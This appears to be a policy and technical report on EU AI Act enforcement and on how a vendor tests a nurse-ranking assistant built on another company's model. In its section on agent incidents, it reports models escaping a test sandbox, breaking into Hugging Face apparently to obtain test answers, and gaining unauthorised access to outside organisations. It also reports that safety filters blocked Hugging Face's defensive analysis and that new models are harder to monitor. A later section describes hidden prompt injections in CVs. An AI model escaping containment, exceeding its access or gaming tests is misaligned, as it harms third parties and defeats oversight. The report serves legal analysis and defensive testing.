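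A developer that has not signed the Code still has the same legal duties. Until there is a harmonised standard, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that developers compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

A developer that signs promises to follow a method, and the Commission depends heavily on what the developer tells it. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders about this weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their argument that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, so the EU must be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. For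 Odell, a developer's signature is a reason to expect that evaluations took place, but not evidence of how the model performed in them.

### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

For the first year, the AI Office could talk to developers but not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require changes. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

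The rules for these evaluations came into force on 10 August, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces them. The Commission can request access through the model's API, or to its source code, its parameters and the machines that run it. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A developer that could watch the tests might learn what to fix before the next round.

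Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Office's powers extend. By the Commission's account, they include asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the new rules also allow interim measures that keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry contradicted the Commission's account when he told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can do no more than impose fines. His further point, that a ban may achieve little if people can still get the model online, is more convincing.

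The Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its next step is a request for information, following the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 91*. The request must state its purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The first such requests went out on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported on 1 September that the EU had asked dozens of companies for information after a series of incidents. A week later, MLex put the total at more than 30. Both reports probably describe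 the August requests.

The Commission's own statements are narrower. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, discussed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. According to the article, more than 30 companies were asked about copyright. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had been asked about safety, but did not name them or say how many there were. She said the Office had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them.

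The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. The Office also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders. Access matters because an outside evaluator with two days and a chat window will find much less than one with a month and the model's internal records.

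The Office has few people to read the answers. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 people in the unit responsible, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports 40 working on AI safety.

### The agent incidents, and whether the Act covers them

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reconstructs the incident from both companies' statements. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off some safety filters to measure their full ability. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only software connecting the test environment to the outside, and used it to reach the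 internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests for information.

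Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, writes that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

Article 2(8), the Act's exemption for testing before release, may cover the companies. Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, while Article 55 applies to developers of models already on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

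The European Commission told MLex that internal use, including this sort of testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Its earlier *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this reading some support. It says that a developer that builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service has normally placed the model on the market. It makes an exception for purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. However, it is not obvious that a test run counts as putting a system into service.

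Critics of a broad exemption also point out that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is sensible policy, but OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, and the Act's rules on such testing are written for planned tests.

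Which models were involved may matter more. OpenAI named one of the two as GPT-5.6 Sol and described only the other as pre-release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for work before release would fit it poorly, although OpenAI could reply that the version without filters was a separate test version. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, which would be odd if everything before release were exempt.

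Even if the Act applies, the incident must be serious enough to report, which HSF Kramer thinks depends on its consequences. The Act's definition centres on death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Stolen passwords do not clearly fall into any of these categories. The Code explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory may have promised to report more than the Act requires.

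Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green politician who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption is that broad.

### Why the developer's tests cannot replace tests of the product

Even if the developer of Odell's model does everything in the Code and the model passes, the hospital won't know whether the assistant ranks nurses fairly and accurately.

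Some developers test for bias, but a good result does not rule out a fault in the product. Suppose the developer changes the names on thousands of otherwise identical CVs and finds no difference in how the model rates them. Odell then adds an instruction to prefer applicants with unbroken employment. The model follows it, and nurses who took time off to raise children, most of them women, move down the list. The developer's test could not have found this fault because Odell had not yet written the instruction.

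Small error rates also compound inside a product. Suppose the model reads each fact from a CV correctly 98% of the time, and the assistant needs 12 facts about each applicant. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 12 right is 0.98¹², or about 78%. Even if the developer's 98% figure is accurate, the hospital's assistant would misread at least one fact in roughly 86 of 400 applications.

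A safeguard that improves the developer's score can make a product worse. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an openly available model on its own servers instead. Odell could have a milder version of this problem with a nurse from an addiction clinic whose CV mentions heroin and overdoses. If a filter rejects the text and Odell's software treats the missing answer as a low score, the nurse goes to the bottom of the list.

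Odell should still read the developer's results, since they help it decide what to test. For example, if the developer reports that the model has trouble with instructions hidden in documents, Odell should test it on CVs that contain hidden instructions.

### What a vendor can demand, ask for and look up

Many developers publish a system card (sometimes called a model card) when they release a model. It typically describes the model's intended uses and known weaknesses, and gives test results for refusals, resistance to attack, false statements and dangerous capabilities. Some cards include findings from outside evaluators. A card is often the only source of test results that Odell can get without negotiating. However, the developer chooses what to include, and Odell has to check that the card describes the same version, settings and filters that it buys through the programming interface.

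| What Odell wants | Can it demand this by law? | What a system card may add |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, formats, size limits and licence | Yes, under Annex XII | Usually little |
| Type, origin and cleaning of the training data | Yes, in outline | Sometimes the date at which the data ends |
| Capabilities and limitations | Yes, but the level of detail is open to argument | Scores and examples of known failures |
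| Evaluation and red-team results | No clear right, so Odell must ask | A selection, often without the test questions |
| The full model report for the AI Office | No, it can only ask | Some of the same results, in shorter form |
| Results for ranking job applicants | No general right | Perhaps a broad bias test |
| Prompt notice of incidents involving the model | No, so it belongs in the contract | Past incidents, if the developer mentions them |
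| Advance notice of changes, or a version that stays fixed | No, so it belongs in the contract | A new card once the new model is out |

From December 2027, Odell should find it easier to get test results that Annex XII leaves out, because it can use the written agreement with suppliers under Article 25(4) to press for them. It would do well to ask for them before signing a long contract, while it can still choose another developer.

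If a developer withholds something it owes under Article 53, Odell can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission asks for reasons and, where possible, supporting documents, in any official EU language (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear Odell before closing them without a decision against the developer. The Commission treats complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones. Odell may therefore hesitate to complain, because it has 120 people and both its products depend on the developer's model.

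## Testing a high-risk system before it is sold

Under the high-risk rules, Odell must test the finished ranking assistant before selling it, whatever the developer has already tested. Articles 9, 10, 14 and 15 of the AI Act describe what the system has to achieve but set no pass marks, so Odell must choose its own before it sees any results.

### What the four articles require

Article 9 requires a risk management system, which is a repeated procedure. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the vendor must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must remove risks through design where technically feasible, limit those it cannot remove, and give buyers the information they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who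 decides this. In practice, the vendor judges first, and a national authority may later disagree.

Paragraph 8, the main rule on testing, requires the vendor to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is a measure, such as the share of qualified applicants the assistant rejects. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen, such as 5%. Both must be set in advance, so a vendor cannot measure 7% and then declare that anything up to 8% is fine.

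Article 10 covers data and mostly concerns companies that train models. If a vendor develops a system without training techniques, paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 10* applies the requirements only to test data. Odell doesn't train models, so it can probably rely on this paragraph. Its test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place where the system will be used, so for the hospital in Lyon it must include French CVs and French nursing diplomas. Odell must check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them.

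The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the people who oversee a system to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's answer without checking it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means withstanding errors and faults, including those that arise when people or other software interact with the system. Cybersecurity includes resisting outsiders who try to change the system's output. The vendor must state the accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for buyers.

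### Choosing a measure and a limit

In statistics, accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act uses the word more broadly. The Commission's request for technical standards describes accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task. That leaves the vendor to decide which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result is good enough.

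All four choices affect who suffers from the errors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma". Odell would have the same problem if only 5% of applicants were qualified, because an assistant that rejected everybody would be right 95% of the time.

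Odell therefore measures two kinds of error separately. Suppose the assistant scores each application from 0 to 100, and the hospital's recruiters do not open anything below 40. If a qualified nurse scores 35, the assistant has wrongly rejected her. If an unqualified applicant scores 60, a recruiter wastes ten minutes. Lowering the cut-off would reject fewer qualified nurses but waste more of the recruiters' time, so somebody has to decide how many extra hours are acceptable to avoid losing one nurse. Combining the two error measurements into one figure would involve the same decision, but the hospital would not see it.

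Human performance is a natural starting point for the limit. Odell might ask experienced recruiters to screen 500 applications and find that they wrongly reject 7% of the qualified applicants. A limit of 5% would then be an improvement. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with an average person or the best one, and whether it replaces that person or only helps. One reason to be stricter with software is that the assistant would repeat a mistake, such as undervaluing Romanian diplomas, at every hospital that bought it, while a recruiter would make it at only one.

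Odell chooses 5% and writes down why. An authority could still find 5% too high, and nothing in the Act would settle the disagreement.

### From a list of risks to a test plan

Odell next lists how hospitals will use the assistant and how they might misuse it. Some misuses need no measurement. For example, a hospital might want the assistant to send unchecked rejection letters, but Odell can leave that function out. For the remaining risks, Odell writes a plan before testing starts.

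| Risk | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants lose their chance | Share of them who score below 40 | At most 5%, overall and in each group |
| Recruiters read too many unsuitable applications | Share of unqualified applicants who score 40 or more | At most 30% |
| The assistant favours men or women | Lower selection rate divided by the higher one | At least 0.8 |
| The result depends on luck | Share of applications that cross the cut-off when Odell repeats the test | At most 2% |
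| Explanations contain invented facts | Share of explanations with at least one | At most 3% |
| Hidden text raises a score | Share of attempts that lift an unqualified applicant to 40 or more | At most 1% |
| Recruiters trust the ranking too much | Share of planted mistakes that they notice | At least 70% |

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) give a longer list of questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Working with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they broke Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation annex into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for a recruitment system much like Odell's. One question is which features of a candidate the vendor assumes will predict job performance. The vendor could get part of the evidence from an ablation test, in which it removes one part of each CV and records how the score changes. If deleting the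 hobbies section moved nurses' scores by ten points, Odell would have a fault to investigate.

The questions help Odell find risks it has overlooked, but Odell could answer all 488 and still not know whether 5% is the right limit. Punzi and colleagues leave an empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work. They also find that some evidence, such as a direct analysis of which features the model weighs most, may be available only for open models.

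### Building the test set and running the test

To count wrongful rejections, Odell needs applications from people it knows to be qualified. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a central difficulty, because outsiders lack large collections of résumés that have a known correct ranking and that developers have not already used for training. Past hiring decisions are a poor substitute because, if a hospital used to overlook older nurses, an assistant that also overlooked them would be scored as correct.

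Odell instead obtains old applications from several hospitals and records why the hospitals first collected them, as Article 10 requires for personal data. Two experienced nursing recruiters independently compare each application with the written requirements of the job, without seeing the assistant's score, and a third settles disagreements. Odell can also create cases with a known answer by deleting a required licence from a suitable application. Engineers must not use the test cases when adjusting the assistant's instructions, or they will tune the assistant to those particular nurses.

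The test has to use the configuration that Odell will sell, including the exact model version, instructions, settings, safety filters, the software that extracts text from PDF files and the cut-off of 40. Odell also simulates faults by cutting the connection to the model, submitting a crooked scan and making a filter block a harmless CV. In each case the application should go to a recruiter.

Odell records the limits, the configuration, every result and any failed attempts. The record later goes into the technical file.

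### A result of 4.2% against a limit of 5%

Odell tests the assistant on 1,000 qualified applicants, and it wrongly rejects 42 of them, or 4.2%. That is below the limit, but another 1,000 applicants would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If Odell repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate.

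The simplest textbook formula for such an interval works badly on small tests, especially when errors are rare. If the assistant made no errors in 50 cases, the formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, even though 50 cases can't prove that the assistant never makes errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) demonstrates this failure and includes the Wilson interval among the alternatives. For the same result, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7.1%.

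For 42 errors in 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.1% to 5.6%. This range includes the 5% limit, so Odell has not shown whether the assistant meets it.

The Act does not specify whether the measured rate or the upper end of the interval must be below the threshold. Odell should decide this in advance too, or it will be tempted to choose the rule that lets it pass. The upper end is the safer choice because it makes the vendor gather enough evidence. Under that rule, Odell would need 36 errors or fewer in 1,000 cases to pass.

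How many cases would be enough if the measured rate stayed at 4.2%? The upper end of the Wilson interval falls to 5% when the number of cases is

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ (0.05 − 0.042)² ≈ 2,850.

Here 1.96 is the constant for 95% confidence, and 0.008 is the gap between the limit and the measured rate. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap would quadruple the number of cases needed. Even 2,850 is optimistic, because if the true rate is 4.2%, about half of such tests will measure a higher rate and fail. For an 80% chance of passing, Odell would need about 5,550 qualified applicants, and two recruiters must first assess all of them by hand.

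Improving the assistant may be cheaper. Suppose Odell lowers the cut-off to 35 and then finds 31 errors among 1,000 new applicants. The interval is then about 2.2% to 4.4%, and the assistant passes, as long as recruiters don't have too much more to read. The applicants must be new because Odell chose the fix after studying the old ones.

Odell must also count its attempts. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 5% would pass this test about once in 40 tries by luck. If Odell tested ten fresh samples without improving the assistant, the chance of at least one pass would be about 22%.

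### Comparing groups of applicants

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose that 850 of the 1,000 qualified applicants in Odell's original test trained in the EU and 150 trained elsewhere, and that the assistant wrongly rejected 27 of the first group (3.2%) and 15 of the second (10%). The confidence interval for the second group runs from about 6% to 16%, so the assistant clearly exceeds the 5% limit for them. It might not recognise foreign diplomas, in which case Odell could add a table of equivalent qualifications. To show that the fix worked, Odell would need to test the assistant on about 460 qualified applicants who trained outside the EU, even if the measured rate fell to 3%.

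Odell also compares selection rates, using 1,000 ordinary applications, qualified or not, half from men and half from women. The assistant puts 150 of the 500 men above the cut-off, or 30%, and 126 of the 500 women, or 25.2%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.84.

Odell took its limit of 0.8 from the "four-fifths rule" in American employment practice, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes this as a rule of thumb, since a low ratio is not enough to prove discrimination. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove fairness either, and European law gives no safe harbour at that figure. Odell's sample is also too small to distinguish equal treatment from a ratio well below the limit, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.69 to 1.03.

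A paired test, in which only the name changes, can detect smaller differences. Suppose Odell runs 1,000 applications through the system, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and the outcome differs for 48 pairs. In 34 of those pairs only the man's copy passes, and in 14 only the woman's does. If names had no effect, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 100 tests. The test would still miss a preference for unbroken employment, so Odell needs the group comparisons as well.

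Researchers have run paired tests on a much larger scale. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs each and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations of models. Castleman and colleagues also found that models sometimes favour historically marginalised groups and do not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. Odell should therefore look for differences in both directions and cannot assume that a result for last year's model holds for a new one.

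The design of a test can create an apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), when models compared two résumés, the results depended heavily on the order of the résumés and on whether the model had to pick a winner. The same study found that models could still infer ethnic and cultural background from the prose of résumés that had no identifying fields, so deleting names is not a complete remedy. When the models scored candidates separately, any common ethnic effect was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted every candidate, so differences in their shortlisting could not be measured. These results are reassuring about large effects in those tests, but they are weak evidence of how the models would treat candidates at a hospital that can interview only 20 people.

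To compare applicants by ethnic origin, Odell may need data that European privacy law specially protects. Data on sex does not have this special protection. The July amendments moved the permission to use specially protected data into a new article, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces in *Art. 4a AI Act*. Odell may use such data only if it is strictly necessary for detecting or correcting bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must restrict access, record its reasons and delete the data afterwards.

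Odell also may not pass the data to anyone else, which is a problem for products built on another company's model. If the text of a test case includes an applicant's ethnic origin, Odell sends it to the model's developer with the rest of the case. Odell should keep that information in a separate file and match it to the scores afterwards. Article 4a now lets buyers do this analysis too, so the hospital could make the comparison itself and give Odell only the totals. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that a buyer's actions can also cause bias.

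### Answers that vary, and text without one right answer

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so one run may not be typical. Odell puts each of its 1,000 applications through the assistant five times. This produces 5,000 scores from only 1,000 applicants, so treating the scores as independent cases would make the interval far too narrow. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests language models on detecting money laundering, reports variation between five runs separately from the uncertainty due to the sample of cases, and neither was always larger.

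Averages can also hide unstable results. If a nurse's application scores 44, 38, 45, 37 and 43 in five runs, her average is above the cut-off, but the assistant would reject her in two of them. Article 15 requires consistent performance, so Odell counts the applicants whose outcome changes between runs and sends borderline scores to a recruiter.

The short explanation beside each rank is harder to test, because many explanations could be correct. Odell can define specific faults, such as a claim that doesn't appear in the CV, and ask people to look for them. Having people check thousands of explanations is expensive, so vendors often use another language model to grade them. A grading model also makes mistakes, and a larger test does not average them out if they tend to go in the same direction.

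*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which statistical tests on uncorrected grades from a language model found differences that did not exist. For many measures of agreement between the grading model and people, this risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". A vendor therefore cannot justify uncorrected grades by showing that the grader usually agrees with humans. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of human grades to estimate and correct the grader's bias.

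In the simplest form of the method, suppose the grading model finds invented facts in 3% of 2,000 explanations. Recruiters then check a random 200 of them. The grading model flagged 6 of those 200, and the recruiters find the same 6 plus 4 that it missed, for a total of 10, or 5%. Odell adds the difference of two percentage points to the grading model's overall figure and gets 5%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 7%. The uncorrected 3% would have met Odell's limit. The 200 human grades alone would have given an interval of about 3% to 9%, so using the grading model's results as well narrowed the interval somewhat.

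### Hidden text in applications

Applicants have an obvious reason to influence the assistant, and they control the document it reads. Some hide text in their CVs, often in white on a white background, so that only the model reads it. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study that found hidden prompt injections, text meant to manipulate the model, in around 1% of about 200,000 real résumés. At that rate, about four of the hospital's 400 applications would contain them.

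*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gives examples of hidden text that contains no command, including long lists of skills, copied job requirements and an extra professional certificate. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions would miss most of these. Odell could instead compare the file's text with what is visible on the page, and ask a recruiter to look at any mismatch. Automatic rejection would be unfair to applicants whose CV template happened to contain invisible text.

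To test this defence, Odell adds hidden text to unqualified applications and counts how many rise above the cut-off. This result can't be generalised in the same way as the 4.2%, because the qualified nurses in the test set can be a fair sample of future nurses, while the attacks are only those that the testers thought of. If all 500 attempts failed, the upper end of the Wilson interval would be about 0.8%, but that limit would not apply to tricks that applicants invent later. Odell should therefore test with both a fixed list of attacks and people who adapt their attacks.

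### Whether recruiters notice mistakes

Odell can test whether human oversight works. It gives each of 12 recruiters a ranked list containing five planted mistakes. One is an explanation with the false claim that a nurse has no licence, although her CV includes the number. The recruiters notice 33 of the 60 mistakes, or 55%, below Odell's minimum of 70%. Another group reads the same applications without scores or explanations. If that group spots more of the missed licences, the assistant is probably making recruiters less careful.

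Odell could show the relevant lines of the CV beside each explanation, then test again with other recruiters. That would not help with wrongful rejections, since recruiters never open applications below the cut-off. Odell could add a few randomly chosen low-scoring applications to every reading list to give recruiters a chance of finding those errors.

### Research that turns the articles into tests

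Vendors would have less work if researchers could supply a ready-made set of tests. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) was the first large attempt to create one for language models. It translated the Act into technical requirements, matched them to existing benchmarks and tested 12 models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that the suite had about 27 benchmarks and that no model fully complied. COMPL-AI also found serious shortcomings in the benchmarks, so a low score may partly reflect a poor test.

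A more recent tool, *VERA* (2026), displays test results against the Act's requirements on a dashboard. Its evaluation covered four small open models, 15 benchmarks and five of the 12 requirements that the tool can score from benchmarks, because the full set needed more computing power than was available. Most of the tests used a sampling budget of 150. If a model got 90% of 150 questions right, the Wilson interval would run from about 84% to 94%, so small differences between models would mean little. VERA also combines robustness, cyber resilience, privacy and toxicity into one "Trust Factor", so a good score on toxicity could offset a poor score on privacy.

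Neither suite would have found the 10% error rate among foreign-trained nurses, because both test the model and not the assistant.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the complete system. It groups the Act's duties under 11 headings and lists ways of verifying each, divided into controls and tests of behaviour. It lists seven methods for robustness and safety, five of them tests, and seven for human oversight, all of them controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over. Odell's experiment with planted mistakes would supply the missing test of human oversight. Some of the listed tests mainly confirm that the vendor did something. For red-teaming, the assessor checks whether the vendor carried it out, and there is no numerical threshold for a good result.

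The checks in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* have the same limitation. One is a yes-or-no item on whether the vendor has completed and recorded robustness test reports. Odell could truthfully answer yes even if the reports showed many failures.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) measures how well language models can judge whether a system complies with Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act. A vendor might use such a model to look for gaps in its documents, but the model would not rerun the tests those documents report.

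### Are the duties too vague to test against?

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions are too vague, and questions how detailed the coming standards will be. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also identify legal shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The wording of Article 15 supports both papers. It requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in one paragraph and a system "as resilient as possible" to errors in another. Odell could always pay for another test or backup server, so it cannot tell from the text when it has done enough.

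Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reply that one number could not work for every system. The Act covers cancer detection, exam marking and border control, and an error rate that is tolerable in one would be absurd in another. They think vendors should choose deliberately, explain their choices and show separate results. American guidance is moving in the same direction. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using a universal test.

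It is possible to test for compliance. Once Odell has fixed its limit and its rule for handling uncertainty, the 4.2% result can be checked against them, and here it fails. A vendor that set no limit, or chose one after testing, has broken Article 9, however vague the word "appropriate" may be.

Vendors can still set the limits their own products are tested against. A competitor could choose a limit of 15%, measure 12% and announce a pass, while Odell's better assistant failed a stricter one. The competitor would have to declare its accuracy in the instructions, and an authority could reject its limit as inappropriate, but the hospital could not compare the two products by knowing only whether each had passed. Common tests for particular uses, such as screening nurses, would make comparison easier. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement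 methods, but in April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing them.

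## The technical file, standards and conformity assessment

Odell's test results become evidence under the AI Act when Odell puts them in its technical file, the documentation Article 11 requires before a high-risk system goes on sale. The file must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. Odell then checks the file against the Act, signs a declaration that the assistant complies, adds the CE marking and registers the product. Suppose Odell does this for a new version of the ranking assistant, built on a newer model and launched in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties begin.

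### Annex IV, heading by heading

Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the file under nine headings. Odell can write most of it, but some parts depend on the company that trained the model.

| Heading | What Odell can supply | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, the screens recruiters see, instructions for use | The model's exact version and how to connect to it |
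| 2. Elements and development | Its instructions to the model, design choices, test data, test reports, security measures | Architecture, training methods, origin and selection of the training data |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Accuracy overall and by group, foreseeable harms, how recruiters oversee the system | Known weaknesses of the model |
| 4. Suitability of the metrics | Why it measures wrongful rejections | Nothing |
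| 5. Risk management | Risks, countermeasures and the risk that remains | Risks that the developer has found in the model |
| 6. Changes over the system's life | Changes to the instructions, cut-off and software | Notice of changes to the model |
| 7. Standards | The standards it followed, or what it did instead | Usually nothing |
| 8. EU declaration of conformity | A copy | Nothing |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | Its monitoring plan | Notice of faults, and the date the model will retire |

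Heading 2 is the hardest for a company like Odell. It covers the system's general logic, what it optimises for and, "where relevant", the training data. Odell can explain that its software extracts the text of a CV, sends it to the model with two pages of instructions and gets back a score, but it can't explain why the model gave a nurse 62 and not 58. The model's developer probably couldn't either, since nobody can fully trace a large model's answer to its causes.

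Annex IV allows for products built on other companies' models. The file must state which pre-trained systems or tools the vendor took from third parties, and how the vendor used, integrated or modified them. For the training data, Odell can copy the outline that the developer must give every vendor, and use its written agreement with the developer to ask for more. If the developer refuses, Odell should record the question, the answer and the test that covers the gap. For instance, if the developer won't reveal how much French medical text was in the training data, Odell can report its results on French nursing CVs, which are better evidence anyway. No vendor has yet had to defend such a file, so it is unknown whether an authority would accept that reasoning.

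### An entry from Odell's file

Part of the entry on wrongful rejections, under heading 2, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product tested | Ranking assistant 3.0, with the model version, instructions, filters and table of foreign diplomas on sale from January 2028; cut-off of 35 |
| Requirement | Articles 9(8) and 15 (accuracy) |
| Metric | Share of qualified applicants who score below the cut-off |
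| Limit | Upper end of the 95% Wilson interval at most 5%, overall and for applicants trained outside the EU; fixed on 1 September 2027 |
| Data | 1,000 qualified applicants to French hospitals, plus a separate sample of 470 who trained outside the EU; none used in development |
| Result, 2 November 2027 | 31 of 1,000 wrongly rejected: 3.1% (2.2% to 4.4%). Outside the EU: 14 of 470, or 3.0% (1.8% to 4.9%). Pass |
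| Earlier result, 14 September 2027 | 42 of 1,000: 4.2% (3.1% to 5.6%), with a cut-off of 40 and no diploma table. Fail |
| Known gaps | No CVs in languages other than French; no figure from the developer for French medical text in the training data |
| Signature | Head of testing, 5 November 2027 |

Odell has to include the September failure, because Annex IV requires "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. Including it also makes the later pass more credible, since a reader can see what Odell changed and how many times it tried.

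An authority could compare the date of the limit with Odell's version history to check whether Odell chose 5% before seeing the results. The Act also gives authorities access to test data, so an authority could repeat the test if the developer still offered that model.

### A shorter form for smaller companies

Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. The July amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Odell qualifies as a medium-sized company.

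The amended Article 11, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to create a form for simplified technical files but sets no deadline. A company that wants to simplify its file must use that form, and outside assessors must accept it.

The form can save Odell some writing, but it doesn't reduce the testing. Articles 9 to 15 apply in full to companies of any size, and Odell still needs 1,000 assessed applications to support a one-line answer about accuracy. Odell would be wise to keep its full test reports even if the form has room only for a summary.

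### Quality management, logs and instructions

The technical file describes one product. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company develops, tests and corrects all its high-risk products. The article lists 13 subjects for these procedures, including testing, data management, incident reports and staff responsibilities. Odell might forbid the release of a new version until the head of testing has signed the results. The procedures should be proportionate to the company's size, but the amended article adds that vendors must still keep the rigour needed for their systems to comply.

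Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that the vendor and buyer can spot risks and monitor how it works. The article doesn't list what an applicant-ranking tool should record. Odell could log the time of each ranking, the versions of the model and instructions, the score, any blocked text and whether a recruiter overruled the result. Odell can also log what it sends to the developer and what it gets back, but not how the developer's system processes the request.

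Article 13 requires that buyers get instructions for use stating the accuracy they can expect, the conditions that may reduce it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. Odell could write that the assistant wrongly rejects about 3.1% of qualified nurses, with an interval of 2.2% to 4.4%, and that Odell has tested it only on applications in French to French hospitals. A hospital in Brussels hiring Dutch-speaking nurses would then know that the figure doesn't apply to them. A claim such as "over 95% accurate" would leave out the kind of error and the people concerned.

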